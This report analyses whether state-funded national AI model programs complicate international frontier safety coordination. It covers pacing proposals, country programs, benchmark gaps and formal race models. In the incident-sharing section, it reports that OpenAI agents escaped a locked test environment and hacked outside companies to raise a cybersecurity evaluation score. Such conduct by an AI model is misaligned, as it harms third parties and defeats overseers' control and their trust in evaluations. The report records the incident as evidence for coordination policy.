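# Does the spread of national AI model programs make frontier safety coordination harder?

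## What is meant by national model programs and by frontier safety coordination?

A national model program is a state-funded or state-directed effort to have a domestic developer train a general-purpose AI model, one that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in many fields. The strongest such models come from companies in the United States and China. Governments elsewhere now fund their own, partly to avoid depending on those two countries. Frontier safety coordination is international agreement on the safety of models at the frontier, meaning the capability level of the strongest AI models at a given time. Officials, researchers and some of the leading companies have pressed for agreement on how to test these models, which of them should be subject to legal duties, how to warn other countries when one causes harm and, more recently, how fast anyone should build the next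 ones. The idea that more builders will make agreement harder combines several claims, each of which could be true or false separately.

Governments often present their programs as part of a "sovereign AI" strategy, a much wider idea. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, uses the phrase for any strategy that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. The paper recommends four approaches, none of which requires training a model: specializing in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries.

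Most of these states are middle powers, which here means states with real economic or diplomatic weight that host no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar definition by checking whether any developer headquartered in the country had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for frontier models in Californian law. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and developers measure training compute in FLOP.) France and Canada are the boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold, so both countries still count as middle powers despite having well-known developers. One weakness of this test is that the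 threshold is fixed while the frontier moves, so a country could cross 10²⁶ FLOP some years from now and still be far behind the frontier.

### Kinds of program

The cheapest kind of national program adapts an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A domestic developer takes a foreign model and trains it further on material such as text in the national language or local law and administrative documents. Most of the adapted model's capabilities come from the original training. Schwab and colleagues write that developers set a model's capabilities when they train it, and that every system built on top inherits them, including the dangerous ones. Adaptation gives a country a nationally branded model but adds little to what AI can do worldwide. Further training can also change the model's safeguards, and may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

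A more ambitious program trains a mid-sized model from scratch. The developer chooses the data and the design, and the country gains people who know how to run a large training job. The country also no longer relies on a foreign company to keep publishing its models' parameters. The model will usually be weaker than the best ones available abroad, because its developer has much less compute than the leading foreign companies.

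A few programs might aim to build frontier models. Very few states can muster the chips, power, research staff and money this takes, and they would have to keep supplying them, because a model that matches the frontier at release soon falls behind. An announced aim is weak evidence that a program will reach the frontier, and its effect on coordination depends on how close its models actually come.

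The boundaries between these kinds of program are unclear in practice, mostly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can train a model from random parameters and truthfully call it its own, even if much of the model's ability comes from a foreign system. A program can also start by adapting existing models and move to full training once it has the staff. In this report, an entrant is a developer or state that joins those already training large models, so a state that has only adapted someone else's model hardly counts as one yet.

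### What states would coordinate on

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluation norms are shared rules on which tests to run, how to run them and how to report the results. Under these norms, a participating state is expected to have, or have access to, competent testers, to get them access to the models its developers build, and to accept results that others produced by the same method.

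A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal or treaty duties. Legislators like thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A participating state has to know how much compute its developers are using and impose the agreed duties on those that exceed the threshold.

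Incident sharing covers events in which an AI system caused serious harm, came close to it, or escaped its intended limits. In July 2026, for example, agents built by OpenAI got out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found the same few elements in how nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection handle such events: a commitment made in advance to notify others, procedures that fit together across organizations, and a standing venue where the parties meet. The advance commitment is the hardest of these for a state, because it must promise to report before it knows whether the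 embarrassing incident will be its own.

In all three cases a state can take part without slowing its developers much, though it gives up some secrecy and some freedom to set its own rules. The 2026 proposals go further.

### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worried that AI systems were close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development, which they said the world lacks, rather than an immediate slowdown. They said no company or country would slow down alone because each is under intense competitive pressure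 not to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given a similar warning in June. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported its view that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious actors kept advancing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps, each of which needs agreement from more parties than the last. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian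 ones, so far as compliance can be verified. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that third parties confirm it, and he states explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving their own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also restated the third step of the September plan, in which the United States coordinates with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

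UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed a far larger group. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in Barbados on 23 November he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, he also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks in remarks to the Security Council (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September he had already dismissed voluntary pauses if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. At the close of the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, argued that no country should be shut out of building and testing AI, or of using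 it in the way it chooses. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit thus included calls both for common oversight and for more countries to build AI, and this report is largely about whether those two aims conflict.

One absent state may cause a slowdown to fail, whereas it would only leave a gap in the coverage of evaluation norms. Suppose the leading developers stop, and a follower six months behind continues at the leaders' old speed. It catches up after six months, and the frontier then advances again unless the follower also stops. A halt therefore needs the consent of every developer whose lag is shorter than the halt, and the same applies to a partial slowdown over a longer period. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), which discusses the American side of the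 problem, Leicht argues that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer defects from an industry consensus. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering", though Singer doubts that this position is permanent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) formalize the point in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model with two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, the frontier is the higher of their two capabilities, and a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold, but above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Because the risk depends only on the higher capability, a firm that is behind adds no danger by developing at full speed. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyze, the firm that is behind develops at full speed while the leader moves a chosen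 distance above the threshold and then waits. When the firms are level, both need to hold back.

The number of parties a slowdown needs thus depends on how long it has to last, and people who favor slowing disagree widely about that. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that many years are needed, that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, and that an international deal is therefore probably unavoidable. If Amodei is right, the states that matter are those a year or two behind, but if Lifland is right, states whose programs look modest today could matter too.

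This count of necessary parties is right only if followers can keep advancing once the leaders stop. The essay *America First* raises the possibility that they can't. If releases from developers outside the United States depend heavily on what American models have already shown in public, by distillation or otherwise, coordination among the American companies might be enough to slow everyone. The essay presents this as speculation and suggests measuring the dependence. The possibility still deserves serious attention because it would reduce the number of necessary parties to one state.

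### Counting the actors

"The number of actors" can mean at least three things. The first is the number of states with a model of their own, which rises whenever a national program releases any model, even an adapted open-weight one. The second is the number of states within a year of the frontier, meaning that their best developer can match what the world's strongest models could do at most a year ago. The third and smallest is the number of states able to lead, meaning that they can advance the frontier with nobody ahead to copy from. Every state able to lead is also within a year of the frontier, and every state within a year of the frontier has a model, but the reverse isn't true, so thirty new national models could leave the two smaller numbers unchanged.

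Which states matter depends on the kind of coordination. A slowdown depends on who is close behind the leader and who could lead, though if *America First* is right, only the states able to lead matter. Evaluation norms and incident sharing also concern developers well behind the frontier, who can still test badly or have an accident. Fudenberg and Koh assume that risk depends only on the strongest model, which is reasonable if the fear is losing control of the most capable system. But a model good enough to help with a serious cyberattack is still dangerous after a better one appears. For misuse, the relevant threshold is a fixed level of ability, which more states will reach over time, however far they are from the frontier.

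The number of parties that must coordinate also depends on whether one counts states or developers. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei estimated that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make frontier or near-frontier models. A treaty between the two governments would be enough if both could and would bind their companies. But as of September 2026, according to Leicht and Singer, President Trump had indicated no interest in pacing, so each company has to be persuaded separately.

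### The argument in premises

The simple argument that more actors means harder coordination needs something like the following steps.

1. National model programs increase the number of states that have a developer of their own.
2. Some of those developers will come close enough to the frontier to carry on if the leaders slowed down.
3. Each additional developer near the frontier gives the others more reason to hurry and to economize on safety.
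4. An agreement among more parties is harder to reach, to verify and to keep.
5. A state with a developer of its own is less willing to accept common tests, compute thresholds and incident reports than a state that only uses foreign models.
6. Nothing makes up for these effects: neither rewards and penalties for joining an agreement, nor anything the programs themselves contribute to safety.

Therefore national model programs make frontier safety coordination harder.

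Premise 1 is close to true by definition and shows very little by itself. Premise 2 matters most to the part of the argument about slowing the frontier. Without it, premise 3 has no new developers to apply to, and a pacing agreement can leave the entrants out, which also weakens premise 4. Premise 5 does not depend on premise 2. A state might protect a mediocre national developer as strongly as an excellent one, and then evaluation norms and incident sharing would suffer even if no entrant came near the frontier. Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook because people who make the argument rarely state it, but the conclusion depends on it.

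## Which states are building their own models, and how close are they to the frontier?

South Korea has the strongest AI model outside the United States and China. In August 2026, that model scored 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, while the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63. The index combines results from nine sets of tests, in areas such as coding, science and reasoning over long documents, into one score. The company revises the tests often, so only scores from the same version can be compared. The table uses version 4.1.1, the version for which the news service Edaily reports the Korean results.

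For the other countries, only a lower bound on the gap is available. South Korea's science ministry said the country's best entry outscored every model from outside the United States and China (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). The best tested model from any other middle power was therefore at least 16 points behind the leader.

| State and developer | Kind of program | Public money | Chips | Stated goal | Best-known model | Points behind the leader, August 2026 |
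|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research (Motif until August) | From scratch | Mainly chips | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s in late 2026 | 95 percent of leading performance | Motif 3 | 16 (Motif); 26 to 32 (the others) |
| South Korea: frontier project, developers not yet chosen | Aimed at the frontier | 4.7 trillion won, proposed for 2027 | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | Compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models | None yet | – |
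| Japan: Noetra | From scratch | Up to 1 trillion yen | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs from June 2028 | A base model for robots and industry | None yet | – |
| France: Mistral AI | From scratch | Shares held by the state investment bank | 3,000 Nvidia H200s for its late-2025 model | A European supplier | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | At least 16 |
| Canada: Cohere | From scratch | Up to C$240 million | Data center in Canada | Domestic computing capacity | Command A (2025) | At least 16 |
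| Germany: research consortium | From scratch, small | Federal research grants | Public supercomputer | Cover all official EU languages | Teuken-7B (2024) | At least 16 |
| United Kingdom: none | No model program | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Public supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips | Support domestic AI companies | None | – |
| India: Sarvam AI | From scratch | Subsidized chips | 4,096 Nvidia H100s | Indian languages | 105-billion-parameter model (February 2026) | At least 16 |
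| UAE: two state research bodies | Adapted and from scratch | State research funding | – | Open general-purpose models | Falcon and K2 families | At least 16 |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | Adapted at first | Owned by the sovereign wealth fund | 18,000 Nvidia GB300s in its first order | Arabic-language AI | ALLaM 34B (2025) | At least 16 |
| Switzerland: ETH Zurich and EPFL | From scratch | Public research funding | Public supercomputer | A fully open, multilingual model | Apertus 70B (September 2025) | At least 16 |

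### South Korea

The South Korean government opened a competition in June 2025 to develop a national foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry picked five teams, gave them chips, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages until two were left. In January 2026 it dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then admitted a startup, Motif Technologies, through a selection round that was not in the original rules.

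On 18 August the ministry cut the field to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It eliminated Motif, whose Motif 3 model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, with 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user ratings, and the ministry judged Motif weaker on usability. Motif filed an objection, complaining that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points and asking whether the user tests had hidden the companies' names from the testers (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

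The weights make sense if the government mainly wanted models that Korean companies would adopt, but less sense for a program whose headline target was near-frontier performance. The ministry seems to have noticed this tension. In August, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon publicly asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI trends change every three to six months.

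South Korea's response was a separate frontier project, with a proposed 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of government investment in 2027. In September, officials wanted a model on par with the world's frontier models, according to *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (The Korea Herald, 2026). By October, the goal was a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which are a few months behind the frontier, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). About 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training, and 800 billion won on training data. The state would take equity so that the public shares in any returns, and the companies would have to match the state's investment with private money.

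South Korea's Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the choice had been between giving several companies more GPUs and pooling everything in one effort. The companies told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling, and the ministry is considering a special purpose company to run the effort. The country may therefore end up with fewer developers near the frontier than it has now, each with more resources. This would make coordinating with them easier, whether or not it narrows the capability gap.

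The existing competition will continue beside the new project, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, reports that the competition's two winners can join the frontier effort and that other applicants can also seek the new funding, so Motif could in principle return. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the two winners will be chosen in February and that the frontier project will start in March 2027. Critics quoted in Lee's article doubt that both tracks can survive. They argue that Korean companies will prefer the frontier project's model if it works, and that the country will have paid twice for data and staff if it doesn't. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University added that the first project was also meant to reach the frontier, but the frontier then advanced.

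### Japan

Japan has backed a single consortium. On 30 June 2026 its industry ministry selected Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to receive up to 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion), according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. The first 387.3 billion yen is for a model that will underlie robot control systems, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reported. Forty-four companies and organizations have invested, including robot makers, banks and steel producers. The core members, a national research institute and the AI company Preferred Networks lend Noetra engineers.

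Most of Noetra's computing power will not arrive until 2028. According to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, construction of a site with about 27,500 Rubin GPUs is due to start in April 2027, and operations in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use Japanese computing providers. It plans to start with a reasoning model that is strong in Japanese, in the fiscal year ending March 2027, followed by a model that handles text, images, video and audio together by fiscal 2028. It aims to have a model that understands physical space in fiscal 2030.

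Noetra's program is large and will train models from scratch, but the company has not promised to match the frontier in general ability. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who used to build language models at SoftBank, describes robotics as a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI, according to The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*. NVIDIA (2026), which designed the site with Noetra, puts the site's capacity at 140 megawatts and expects it to support models with around a trillion parameters as it grows. Noetra will also share its pretrained parameters broadly with Japanese developers. This could lead to dozens of Japanese models without increasing the number of developers that can train a large one.

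The Korean and Japanese clusters would each be large enough for a single long training run to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so both countries could stop counting as middle powers under the test that Schwab and colleagues use.

### The other programs

The remaining programs are smaller, or the state has a smaller part in them. Mistral AI is a private company in which the French state investment bank Bpifrance holds shares. Canada's government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing in December 2024. By then, Germany's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, had stopped trying to compete with large general-purpose models of its own. A research consortium used German public money to train Teuken-7B from scratch in the 24 official EU languages and released it in November 2024, but at seven billion parameters it is tiny.

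India chose the startup Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national model on subsidized chips, and Sarvam presented one with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained Falcon models from scratch since 2023, whereas a state university adapted a Chinese Qwen model to make K2 Think, which it released in September 2025. Saudi Arabia's early ALLaM models included adaptations of Meta's Llama 2. Switzerland's Apertus is the most open of these models, because ETH Zurich and EPFL published its training data and methods as well as its parameters.

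The United Kingdom has public supercomputing and a Sovereign AI Unit that supports domestic companies, but no state-funded general-purpose model. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, though its American parent decides what it releases and where.

### Measuring the distance

Motif's score of 47 is about 75 percent of Claude Opus 5's 63, and Upstage's 37 is about 59 percent. Reaching 95 percent would have required a score of about 60, roughly what OpenAI's best model scored in July. These percentages are crude because index points don't measure ability in proportion. According to Edaily, Upstage later scored 42 with another model, Solar Pro 4, which is still below Motif's 47.

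The Korean models look weaker next to free alternatives. On 17 August, the day before the Korean cut, Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese open-weight model, had scored 52. Any Korean ministry or company could have downloaded it and had a better general-purpose model than any of the four contestants had produced. The Korean teams did gain people who can run large training jobs, and two startups outperformed much bigger companies. SemiAnalysis points out that the startups' models were less than half the size of their rivals' and that Motif 3 was comfortably ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

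For a slowdown, the lag in months matters more than the gap in benchmark points. The best evidence concerns open-weight models in general. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the strongest of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The lag depends a good deal on what is being tested, and both figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

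Nobody has published an estimate of Motif 3's lag, but it was perhaps five to nine months behind the closed models when it scored 47 in August. This rough figure is based on the best open-weight models, which scored 44 in mid-June on almost the same version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If they were three to seven months behind the closed models at that point, the closed models would have passed 44 between November 2025 and March 2026. The estimate could be off by several months, and it relies on benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by distillation.

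Positions change quickly, too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model scoring above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June. China's Moonshot AI scored 43 with one model in June and 57 with its next in July. A Korean developer with enough chips might make a similar jump, but one that did not improve its score for a few months would drop well down the ranking. The August scores also can't be carried forward to December, because Artificial Analysis builds the current version of the index, 5.0.1, from a different set of tests.

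### Public budgets beside private ones

The Korean and Japanese sums are modest by the standards of frontier AI, though large for research programs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including some $5 billion on research and training. South Korea's proposed investment for 2027 is $3.5 billion, or about $7 billion if private investors match it in full. Leading companies' spending has risen steeply since 2024. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that a single agreement with Google, worth tens of billions of dollars, would give it well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Noetra's site, which opens in 2028, will have at most about a seventh of that capacity.

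Chips are also only part of the cost. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per Rubin GPU, which puts Noetra's GPUs at roughly $1.5 billion before memory, networking and cooling. At that price, South Korea's 10,000 GPUs would cost about $550 million, but the government has set aside the equivalent of $2.9 billion for them. Unless the ministry counts GPUs differently, most of the money must be for servers, buildings, power and other cluster needs.

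A separate South Korean fund of state and private capital will put more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) into AI-related sectors in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). Only part of that money could pay for training a frontier model, so adding it to the 4.7 trillion won would be a mistake. Most announcements of "sovereign AI" spending call for the same caution because they combine model training with data centers, chip factories and subsidies for users.

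### Why they build

Governments had worried for years about depending on American AI, and in June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two American models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not easily check users' nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models instead of chips.

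As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find, but it complied. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

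As conditions of the restoration, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate the licensing rules if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Foreign governments were not party to the agreement, and they could lose access again through a dispute between the US government and Anthropic.

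Reactions were sharp, especially among allies. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, took the episode as proof that over-reliance on certain models leaves countries vulnerable, according to The Edge Singapore. Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire* quoted Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as writing that he cared about sovereign AI "because it now decides our security". Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously until that weekend. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory body, warned in *Dependence Day?* that advanced AI might stop being a commodity that gets cheaper for everyone and become a scarce resource controlled by a few.

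The cut-off probably made large budgets easier to defend, but it didn't start either the South Korean or the Japanese program. South Korea had started its competition a year earlier. Japan's ministry picked Noetra on the day the controls ended, and a tender of that size takes far longer than 18 days to prepare. Asia Times attributes the Japanese decision to concern that rapid American and Chinese progress could hurt the country's industry and national security.

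To explain why South Korea needs a frontier model, Korean officials have mostly cited the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. Ryu said the government and Korean companies both believed global competition had entered a completely different phase since then. Mythos is Anthropic's strongest line of models for cybersecurity, and Bae told the National Assembly in October that South Korea needed a frontier project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. A week earlier, he had written that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider. Bae has also argued that South Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations.

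These motives matter because different offers would satisfy them. A government that mainly fears another cut-off might accept a reliable guarantee of foreign access and build less. One that wants to defend its networks would need early access to the strongest models. A guarantee of access would not give Japan a robotics industry or South Korea the standing of a third AI power, a phrase its ministry uses.

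### Counting the states

At least eleven states have a model of their own: the United States, China and every country in the table except the United Kingdom. Japan counts because SoftBank and NEC had built language models before Noetra existed. The true number is higher, since the table leaves out many smaller programs.

Two states, or three counting South Korea, are within a year of the frontier. South Korea's inclusion depends on Motif 3, a model from the one team its government eliminated from its competition in August. The three remaining teams were well behind Motif 3 at that point, and no published measurement shows whether they were within a year of the frontier. France and Canada have serious developers, but their best models were below Motif 3 in August, and the data do not show by how much. If South Korea's frontier project meets even its October goal, the country will be within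 a year of the frontier regardless of Motif 3's score. Japan might join this group later, but its robotics program could meet its own goals without bringing the country within a year of the frontier.

Only one or two states could lead at the frontier. The United States can, since its companies lead now. China may be able to, as Moonshot's July model ranked third in the world on the index, within a few points of the top, but it is unclear how fast Chinese developers would advance without American models to learn from. No middle power has yet shown that it could advance the frontier by itself, and a cluster of 10,000 or 27,500 GPUs would be too small to change that while the leading companies build at many times that scale.

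## Do more developers make a race more dangerous?

The third premise of the argument is that each additional developer near the frontier gives the others more reason to hurry and do less safety work. Governments face similar pressure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may have to choose between advancing domestic capability and adopting safety measures that slow development, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Researchers can't experimentally vary the number of developers in the AI industry, so the evidence on its effect comes mainly from formal models. The numerical results of these models depend on invented parameters, so the models are more useful for tracing the steps by which an extra developer would raise the risk, and for checking whether national programs fit those steps. Several of the newest models have only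 two players, so they can't test the premise directly.

### A race between n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from every precaution to none adds one point to a team's score, so when μ is high, capability matters much more than recklessness.

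A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε:

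- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is es. The expected gain is therefore εes/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ is below en, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Otherwise every team takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

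With e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 0 for two teams, 0.6 for five and 0.8 for ten. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of skimping on safety stays the same.

Only the product of e and n matters in this formula, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 choose the same level of safety as two teams with an enmity of 1. If most new programs belong to states on good terms with the leader, counting developers probably overstates the danger. The model can't show by how much, because it assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams.

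### What the teams know about each other

An extra team can also make the race safer. Suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Strong teams can then be careful, while weak teams take more risks. In equilibrium, a team chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if that would exceed 1, and the most capable team always wins. A disaster can therefore happen only if even the best team is fairly weak, which becomes less likely as the number of teams, n, grows. But the denominator also grows with n, so each team takes fewer precautions at any given capability.

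Which effect is larger depends on the parameters. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, each team in a two-team race takes every precaution if its capability is at least 1.5, and the risk is (1.5/4)²/3, or about 4.7 percent. With five teams, that threshold rises to 3, but the risk falls to (3/4)⁵/6, or about 4.0 percent.

This exception is narrow. Under the same formula, the risk falls to a minimum of about 3.1 percent at three or four teams, then rises to 12.5 percent at seven and 34 percent at ten. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams somehow did not remember each other's capabilities.

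In the remaining case, every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. Extra teams raise the risk here by shrinking the average lead, which is μ/(n + 1) with n teams. For μ = 2, it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.18 with ten.

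The table gives the risk of disaster in percent, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity and range of capability | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | Nothing | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | Its own capability | 33 | 67 | 82 |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | Every capability | 42 | 67 | 82 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |
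| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Its own capability | 4.7 | 4.0 | 34 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | Every capability | 12 | 27 | 44 |

The number of teams usually affects the risk, but so do the other parameters. If every team's capability is public, ten teams with moderate enmity and a high return to skill run about the same risk as two teams with high enmity and a low return to skill.

### Only the runner-up matters

The version with public capabilities fits national programs best, because most of them publish their models and outside testers can score those models soon afterwards. In that version, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a program too weak to come second doesn't affect it.

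Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.9, the runner-up has 1.6, and e = 0.5. The lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. Ten new programs with capabilities of 1.5 or less would leave the risk at 40 percent. One new program at 1.75 would halve the lead and raise the risk to 70 percent. One at 2.4 would take the lead by 0.5, which is enough for it to take every precaution, so the risk would fall to zero.

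By this logic, most of the eleven or more states with their own models don't affect how careful the leader is, because other American and Chinese models rank between theirs and the leader's. South Korea's frontier project would matter if it narrowed the leader's lead. Its October goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which would not be enough to do that.

The formulas that contain n don't describe the arrival of such programs well, because they assume that every team draws its capability from the same range. In these formulas, going from five teams to ten adds five teams that are each as likely to win as the original five. A program with a small fraction of the leaders' compute is far less likely to win, and when the other teams know it is weak, it barely changes their chances.

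This is good news only about the leader's behavior, because in the model the race ends with the first AI and only the winner's precautions count. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification and lists it among its limitations, since a state that lost the race might still build its own system later. A developer that finishes two years late with poor precautions could cause a disaster that the model leaves out.

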